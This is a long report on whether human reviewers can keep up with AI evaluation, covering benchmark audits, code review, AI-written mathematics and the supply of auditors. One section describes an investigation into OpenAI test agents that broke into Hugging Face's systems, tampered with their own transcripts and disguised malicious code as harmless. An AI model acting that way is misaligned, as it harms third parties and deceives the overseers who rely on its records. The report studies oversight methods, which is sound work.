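A LessWrong critique, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much could depend on human baselines. It uses an alternative measure to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's baselines, and gets the absurd figure in its title. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same measure would give 35.9 minutes. METR doesn't use this measure, and its own estimates are far more stable, but the critique's conclusion that the field needs better human baselines still seems right.

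### One audit or continuing review

A single audit is easy to plan and pay for, but it may come too late. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after the test's release, and the audit mainly gave OpenAI grounds to abandon the test. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 already scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the hardest, which left little room for the repaired test to separate the best models.

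The Leipzig group checked its questions in several stages. Contributors could see all the questions along with the models' answers and solutions, and in several cases their discussion led to corrections. After the workshop, an AI review flagged 16 possible problems. The organisers contacted the questions' authors, who revised 12 questions, and three others were dropped. Authors corrected four more answers as stronger models attempted the questions. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, but the fourth differed from both the model's answer and the old key. A strong model's disagreement with the key is therefore a good reason to ask the author, but not to accept the model's answer.

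This probably took far less expert time than a large audit, because the authors already knew their questions. But it didn't keep the test hard for long. The best single-attempt score rose from 44 in May 2026 to 91 in September, although the later models could also search the web and run code.

Stump and colleagues also show that sound questions aren't enough if the test's setup is wrong. Without a tool for running code, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its allowance on repeated web searches and solved 68 questions, compared with 90 when it had the tool. A person could have spotted this quickly by reading a few failed runs, and adding the tool mattered more than correcting any single answer key.

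Continuing review has its own bias if experts check only the questions that models get wrong. The Leipzig paper rechecked questions that no model had solved, and OpenAI also started from failures. Such corrections mostly raise scores. If a model has memorised a wrong answer from the key, or makes the same mistake as the question's author, it gets credit and nobody checks the question. Experts should therefore also check a few random items that models pass.

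Frequent corrections make it harder to compare old scores with new ones. Epoch AI handled this by labelling the corrected test as version 2 and keeping the first version available. Evaluators can also release small fixes together, then rerun the older models they still care about.

Some faults in a test appear only over time. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which AI agents explored 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 tests of their capabilities. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A scenario that convinced last year's models may therefore need an expert to check it again, even if it hasn't changed.

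In mathematics, software can do part of the checking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems for which models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Experts have to check the 68 problem statements, however many proofs the models produce. AI wrote 18 of those statements, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain because its staff are not Lean experts. All 68 problems were open in August 2026, and Epoch AI has since recorded solutions to 17 of them, some of which may have been found without AI.

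The invented evaluator has time to check her scenarios first. If each transcript takes half an hour, her 200 reviews amount to 100 hours. She could use 20 of those hours to check 20 scenarios, the ten with the most flags and ten others chosen at random, which would leave time for 160 reviews. The contradictory scenario would be at the top of her list, with about 85 flags compared with an average of 9 for the others. With the best split between flagged and unflagged transcripts, her standard error would rise from 1.0 to 1.1 points, but finding the contradictory scenario would move her estimate by a full point.

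## What happens when there is too much material for people to read?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders into its offices to study what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had six days on site over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts to get through, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

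Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Even if each had only one million, one transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 working years. Three people working ten-hour days for six days could together have read three or four.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading instead. OpenAI gave them free credits for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, that sum would have paid for about 3,600 hours of human reading, enough to read 72 of the million-token transcripts.

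### Who read what

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did in what order and whether they worked together. The investigators then chose twelve kinds of behaviour to look for, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for each one. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their findings. The investigators read excerpts, most of which the AI agents had picked out, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

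How people define a behaviour can greatly change how often they find it. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria that included some related behaviour, and put the figure at around 50%. Which figure to use depends on what the investigators want to know, so more reading would not settle it.

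When a search returned only a few results, people could check them all. The search for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct returned ten, three to six of which were real. Nobody knows how many such cases the search missed. The search for successful tampering returned 96 transcripts, but the investigators later found several cases it had missed.

Even the AI agents' findings were too much to read. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had little time to go through the latest results or use them in their report.

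### Tracing a hundred messages

By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent found the author for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

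The first search missed about half of the authors it could have found, but the gap in the data was so large that the conclusion was still right. The investigators could discover this gap only by comparing the 285 transcripts with a separate record, the message board. Reading the transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it.

OpenAI then used a simpler and broader search to supply 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This time the AI agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and the investigators believe it identified the source of six more. They conclude that agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is slightly more confident than the sample alone justifies, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the transcripts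 record a little over 90% of the activity. Asking for the new transcripts was well worth it, because they let the investigators work out the order of events and discover the tampering, which their first search for deception had missed.

The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated this from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a second small check, they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them from the others. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

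The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the investigators had a time that an agent had seen, and it was accurate to within seconds. For the other ten they had only an estimate, which was accurate to within a few minutes. Ten good estimates can't rule out larger errors in as many as a quarter of the other estimates. But the 20 true times would have shown if the method had put every action an hour too late, an error that might not have shown up in any of the 139,000 other tests.

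The message board data held about 20 million entries, and the investigators kept only the 1.2 million that began with the two letters agents used to mark messages. They also examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher, partly through a random sample, and found no sign of deliberate communication. This check is essentially the lawyers' elusion test. However, GPT-5.6 Sol selected the sample, and a random number generator would have been safer.

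### A thousand pages about the transcripts

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could but say they had to rely substantially on the agents. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

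The summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under study. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another agent, running the same model, review the case. It made the account worse by suggesting that the summary might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the step.

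GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. Using a model from another company would have removed this conflict of interest, but might not have removed the shared blind spots. OpenAI also might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

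The investigators reply that a similar study without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, and they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident. The reply is convincing about the need for AI to do the reading, since even $400,000 worth of human readers would have covered only a small part of the material. But it doesn't show that the AI agents' findings were accurate enough, and more human checking might have helped establish that. Reading 300 random excerpts of 2,000 words each would take about 40 hours. If the AI had missed nothing in them, it would probably have missed something in no more than 1% of all such excerpts. In practice the checking would take longer, because the investigators found excerpts hard to understand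 without the surrounding context.

The investigation's independence is also open to question. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates covered, supplied the data and the AI model, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Random samples offer some protection because they can expose gaps in what a company has chosen to share, as the message tracing did.

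### Three times as much code

Software teams face the same shortage of readers every day. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and review had changed as follows:

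| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. People were reviewing more pull requests than before, even though the percentage reviewed had fallen. If the growth in pull requests and the fall in that percentage started from about the same point, the number with a human review rose about 2.4 times and the number without one rose about ninefold.

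The company doesn't seem to have prioritized AI-written code for human review. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for how thorough reviews should be as well as for their number.

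Some signs of quality held steady. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. Reverts are easy to count because nobody has to read the changes, but they reflect only the faults that someone noticed, and fewer people were looking. Engineers could learn more by carefully reviewing 100 random changes that went through without human review. If they found no serious faults, the rate of serious faults among such changes would probably be below 3%.

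This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and the evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", down from about 50% in early 2024.

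Popular open-source projects appear to review much less. In the data behind *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and AI agents alone had reviewed most of the others. About 16% had a recorded review by a person. People may have reviewed more than that, because maintainers sometimes read a change without leaving a comment.

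### Seven hundred proofs in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings.

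Software has done much of the checking so far. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. It also notes that a Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or important.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper. For formalised results, a specialist can let the computer check the steps of the proof and then check whether the Lean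 statement matches the paper's claim. This is much less work than following the proof, but a mathematician who wants to use the written argument still has to read it.

The rest depends on people. A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

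Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and is most worried about those without a Lean version. Some manuscripts are hard to check at all. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. Poor writing leaves readers to do work the author should have done, much as METR and Redwood had to do with the AI agents' thousand pages.

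The errors found so far can't be used to estimate an error rate, because mathematicians tend to read the papers on problems they care about. Checking a random sample of the manuscripts without a Lean proof would provide an estimate, but if each took a specialist 40 hours, 60 manuscripts would take 2,400 hours. It would be faster to start by mapping which manuscripts rely on which others and checking the shared arguments first. One sign error invalidated three papers, so finding it early would have saved readers from working through all three.

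OpenAI has arranged for named experts to check some of its later results. In October it claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that hundreds of publications use the hypothesis, and that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will lead the review. Another claim, on the mathematics behind particle physics, comes with a 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding the proof until it is convinced that the proof is correct. This spares other mathematicians from reading a proof that may be wrong, but it also prevents anyone outside the committee from looking for mistakes.

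### Borrowing the cheapest check

Message tracing is probably the easiest of these checks for other evaluators to copy. The invented evaluator has been assuming that her 10,000 transcripts are a complete record of the agent's work. To test this, she could draw 100 actions at random from the logs of the servers the agent used and look for each one in the transcripts. At two minutes per action, this would take a little over three hours, about as long as seven half-hour reviews.

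If she found all 100, the transcripts would probably be missing no more than about 3% of the logged actions. If she found only 30, roughly the share OpenAI found when it tested the first transcripts, her violation rate would cover less than a third of the agent's actions. In that case, she should get the missing transcripts before paying for more expert labels.

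## Is the supply of qualified reviewers keeping up with demand?

The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI reading because three people could read only a small part of the record themselves. Sean O hEigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge described the field as using flawed tools to supplement "completely inadequate human time", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Governments and AI developers have since promised much more outside evaluation, but the organisations they expect to do it are small. There are far more doctors, lawyers and programmers who can judge an AI system's answers, but developers are also paying for their time.

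### Who has promised audits

California enacted two laws on the subject in September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the one he wrote, SB 813, as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. Under it, the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems. The requirements will cover the IVOs' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. According to CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks state bills, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set them.

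The other law covers the registration of AI auditors. California's Secretary of State entered it in the statutes on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In an earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, auditors had to register from January 2027 before carrying out any audit required by state law. A voluntary framework and a register create little work by themselves. But Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

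Illinois went further in July by requiring audits. Auditors there will check whether companies keep their own promises (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). A Massachusetts bill, which legislators were still negotiating in mid-November, would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have auditors assess whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, though Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass this session.

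The EU's scientific panel has had 60 members since 1 June 2026. TNW reports that the panel can issue an alert about a general-purpose AI model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which allows the European Commission to use its powers of investigation. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. These powers will produce more material for reviewers to assess.

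NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six AI developers signed a White House document on 29 September that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and paying for their work itself, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

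Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, which is two years of one person's time. As a rough estimate, if each of the six companies that signed the White House document needed three such evaluations a year, the pace in the Massachusetts bill, the work would occupy 36 people full-time. Apollo is doing only one of OpenAI's four assessments, on whether models could secretly work against their developers. If the others needed teams of the same size, the total would be 144 people. Later evaluations should go faster than the first, and not all six companies need equal scrutiny, so the real figure could be much lower.

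### The people available

METR had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, soon after it became an independent organisation in December 2023. By August 2026 it had 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider's reporting. In October, CNBC reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

A lack of money doesn't explain the slow growth. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said she could raise the funds for a team many times larger but couldn't find the people. CNBC reports that METR received commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Even if all 50 employees earned the top salary, $71 million would cover their salaries for nearly three years, before computing and other costs.

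Some evaluators have grown faster. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 this year, though its work may require skills that are more common than those METR needs to investigate dangerous behaviour. Newer organisations are very small. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which designs standards for audits, needed $13 million for 14 staff over two years and had raised $7.5 million of it by January, according to Fortune (2026). The full budget comes to about $464,000 per person per year.

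Good figures on vacancies are hard to find, partly because nobody has settled what would qualify someone to fill them. The field has no accreditation, and existing credentials often prove little, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Fathom also describes expertise as split between traditional auditors, who know how to weigh evidence, stay independent and stand behind a written opinion, and AI researchers, who know how the systems fail. Fathom is a policy nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But the head of one auditing firm told Fathom that accreditation was the first thing he would build, because clients can't tell who is able to do the work.

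A full audit also needs specialists from outside AI. Guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. A team of 30 or 50 can't employ all of them permanently, so evaluators will have to bring in specialists for particular jobs.

Part of the shortage comes from how developers schedule testing. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Apollo's six people have about 17 weeks at OpenAI. Fitting the same hours into one week would take about 100 people. Earlier access would therefore relieve some of the pressure sooner than recruitment could.

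Hiring more staff wouldn't fix the evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. For now, some new recruits would have to develop tests instead of applying them.

The need for independence shrinks the pool further. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who chairs the committee that examined SB 813, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about staying on good terms with developers so they will be invited back. A framework from Anthropic, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. That seems right, but it excludes many of the people who know these systems best, because they work for the developers or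 own shares in them.

### Developers are hiring the same specialists

The expert marketplace Mercor has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network and pays out over $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS. At its average rate of $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours of work a day. The hypothetical evaluator's 200 half-hour reviews would take 100 hours, or about 0.3% of that daily total.

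Mercor's chief executive says AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply, though he has reason to describe that work as scarce because he sells it. The shortage also depends on price. One doctor on the platform said his hourly rate matched his medical salary, which suggests that not many doctors would do the work for much less. Evaluators have to compete with hospitals as well as AI developers for doctors' time.

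The size of the network is a poor measure of how many reviewers are available. Its 100,000 members work a total of 36,000 hours a day, or about 22 minutes each, so most probably do no work on a typical day. Officials could similarly overestimate capacity in California if they judged it by the number of auditors on the state's register.

Evaluators also tend to offer less regular work than developers do. They may need a virologist for 20 hours just before a release and then not again for months. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor's contractors, by contrast, might stay on one project for weeks or months. A specialist who wants a steady income will often choose to work for a developer.

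Mint also reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and that it has caught some of them doing so. If contractors did this when validating an AI judge, the "expert" label would be another model's verdict, and any mistakes that model shared with the judge would go unnoticed.

### What happened in peer review

Academic conferences have dealt with a similar surge, and they count both submissions and reviewers. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions and had a programme committee of 28,000. If every paper had needed three reviews, each member would have written about three, a manageable load.

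A conference can keep up in this way because the people who submit papers can also review them, so the supply of reviewers grows with demand. Reviewers are probably less experienced on average as a result, since a committee of that size must include many people who have reviewed very little. AI evaluation doesn't gain reviewers this way. A developer that releases twice as many models may employ more engineers, but they can't serve as its independent reviewers.

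AAAI-26 also tried AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues report that its system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy.

That result is impressive, but it measures what people thought of the reviews, and readers can prefer a review that misses a fatal flaw in the paper. The human committee still decided which papers to accept, so the trial doesn't show how many reviewers the conference could have done without.

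### Where later experts come from

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI could reduce the supply of reviewers as well as increase the demand for them. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long it takes to see whether the work was good. They expect the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check, which they call the *measurability gap*, to widen.

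Some tasks become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to verify. Firms still have a reason to automate these tasks, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues conclude that people's capacity to verify will then limit how much real value AI produces.

They think two forces will erode the capacity for expert review. The first is the *Missing Junior Loop*. People build expertise by doing routine work. Programmers, for example, learn to recognize broken code by fixing hundreds of small bugs. If an agent fixes the bugs instead, the firm saves a salary now but has fewer people who can review an agent's code ten years later. The second is the *Codifier's Curse*, in which senior experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Each expert has good reason to accept this work, since it pays well and refusing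 it would not stop others from accepting.

This is a theoretical argument, and how far it applies to evaluators depends on several assumptions.

The concern that losing junior jobs will reduce the supply of reviewers assumes that reviewers need years of routine practice. That is plausible for a doctor who judges medical advice or a biologist who reads a protocol. It is less clear for people who test frontier models, because the field is too new for a long apprenticeship. The METR researchers TIME met were in their twenties, and TIME wrote that few people had thought as much as they had about how to draw dangerous behaviour out of an AI system. If talented people can learn this work in a year or two, the loss of junior jobs elsewhere matters less to METR than to a hospital.

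The argument also assumes that the need for verification grows with the amount AI produces, which is true when someone has to catch every failure, as in code review or medical diagnosis. But an evaluator who wants to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 needs to review about 300 transcripts and find no failures, whether the agent has produced 10,000 or 10 million. Her workload grows with the number of systems, languages and kinds of task she has to test. In mathematics, software that checks proofs also reduces how much people have to read. The argument therefore applies more strongly to people who approve individual pieces of work than to those who estimate error rates from samples.

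The Codifier's Curse also depends on AI systems learning to produce expert work faster than they learn to check it. If experts' labels made automated judges as good as the experts, a smaller pool of experts would do little harm. Dagens PS gives the example of Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

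Models' judgment seems to be improving more slowly. METR tested it for its capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff were judging models that might take over some of their own work, but they badly need the help, so they had no obvious reason to reject useful designs. Later models may do better, but these results suggest that AI can't yet fill METR's vacancies.

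Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to verify AI, because shared blind spots would create false confidence. In the tests of judge panels, models from different companies often made the same mistakes, which supports this warning.

### How long a training gap stays hidden

If firms stopped training beginners, the pool of experts would look healthy for years. A simple model with invented numbers shows why:

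next year's pool = this year's pool × (1 − share who leave) + new reviewers

Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified reviewers. Each year 8% of them leave and 80 people join after six years of training, so the pool stays the same size. Now suppose the number of people who start training halves.

| Years after the number of trainees halves | New reviewers that year | Size of pool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 1,000 |
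| 7 | 40 | 960 |
| 11 | 40 | 830 |
| 16 | 40 | 717 |
| 26 | 40 | 594 |
| Eventually | 40 | 500 |

Nothing changes for six years, because everyone who joins in that time began training before the cut. After that, the pool gradually moves towards 500, the size at which the 8% who leave equal the 40 who join.

Recovery is slow for the same reason. If someone notices the decline in year 8, when the pool has shrunk to 923, and immediately restores the number of trainees, the first full group will still take six years to qualify. By then the pool will have fallen to about 757.

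Losing experienced reviewers shrinks the pool sooner than cutting training does. Suppose the number of trainees stays the same, but better offers from AI developers raise the share of reviewers who leave each year from 8% to 12%. The pool falls to 960 in the first year and to about 820 by the sixth, when the cut in training would not yet have reduced it at all. An evaluator choosing where to spend money should probably match some of those offers first.

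Demand could matter more than either. If the need for reviews grew by 20% a year, it would about triple in six years, and a pool still at 1,000 reviewers would be far too small. All reviewers are also interchangeable in the model, although a field might have plenty of programmers and only three people who can judge a particular biology protocol.

### Are beginners losing their place?

Halving the number of trainees is a severe assumption. The best-known evidence of harm to beginners comes from US payroll records tracked by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If the number of trainees in the model fell by 19% instead of half, the pool would gradually approach 810. The two figures are not quite comparable, because employment includes everyone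 in a job, while the model counts only people starting out. If firms stop hiring but keep their young workers, the number of people starting out falls faster than employment.

Economists disagree about the cause. Some blame remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. This is plausible, since Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received more feedback on their code. If remote work is responsible, beginners are still losing the practice they need, but limiting AI use would not restore it.

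Other analyses find no rise in graduate unemployment. This is reassuring about graduates' incomes, but it doesn't show whether there will be enough qualified reviewers. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer and now sells insurance is employed but will not be reviewing code in ten years. Researchers would also need to track how many people enter each specialism and stay in it.

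People who keep their jobs may also lose skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

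The study did not assign AI at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real and also occurs in judge validation, experts who usually read transcripts with the judge's flags on screen would do worst on the blind, unflagged samples, where the evaluator most needs them to notice what the judge missed.

In a trial of how people acquire a skill, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, which is close to what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

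Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use it, so stronger programmers may simply have asked more questions. The trial was also small, and it tested people right after a single short session, so it's unclear whether they would have caught up with more practice.

None of these studies followed people who review AI systems for a living. Nobody seems to have measured whether evaluators get worse at spotting violations after a year of working from a judge's flags, or whether beginners who learn from AI summaries ever become good at reading raw transcripts. The closest thing to direct evidence is METR's trouble with hiring, and a drop in the number of juniors being trained is unlikely to be the cause. AI systems have been able to do much junior work for only a few years, so if training takes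 about six years, most of the people who missed out on it would not have finished yet.

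## How can a standing pool of qualified reviewers be maintained?

With the best split between flagged and unflagged transcripts, the invented evaluator's 200 reviews are as precise as about 570 random ones. The 370 reviews she saves would have taken 185 hours, and about 94% of them would have been of acceptable transcripts. Reviewing those is dull for an expert, but it teaches beginners what an agent's ordinary work looks like and keeps experts in practice. The plan that saves the most expert time this year may therefore leave fewer experts later. Radiologists, pilots and airport security staff have faced a version of this problem.

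### Minimum volumes and test sets in breast screening

England's NHS Breast Screening Programme expects everyone who reads mammograms to report at least 5,000 cases a year, of which at least 4,000 must be screening cases. Other countries ask for less. The minimum is 480 in the United States and 2,000 in Australia. According to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), the English figure began as expert opinion. The study then tested it on three years of records from 759 readers, covering 6.1 million women:

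| Cases read per year | Women recalled for more tests | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Busier readers raised fewer false alarms and found just as many cancers. Practice may be the reason, but services may also give more work to readers who are already good. However, *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* cites Norwegian data in which sensitivity tended to fall above 10,000 cases a year.

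Fewer false alarms would help an AI evaluator too. If the true violation rate is 5.9%, an expert who wrongly flags 2% of acceptable transcripts adds almost two percentage points to the measured rate.

Reading volume doesn't show whether a particular reader misses cancers, because cancers are rare. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that it takes about 2,770 mammograms a year to say with 95% confidence that a reader is performing adequately. In the American practice it examined, one year of data was enough to judge readers' recall rates but not their cancer detection.

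British readers therefore also have to take PERFORMS, a test released twice a year with 60 cases, a high share of them cancers. The scores seem to reflect performance in real screening. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with their screening records. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored higher than those who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

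There is weaker evidence that the tests also improve reading. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) followed 317 readers and found that their recall rate was lower after an optional case set about features that don't need a recall, but this was a before-and-after comparison.

### What AI did to the reading load

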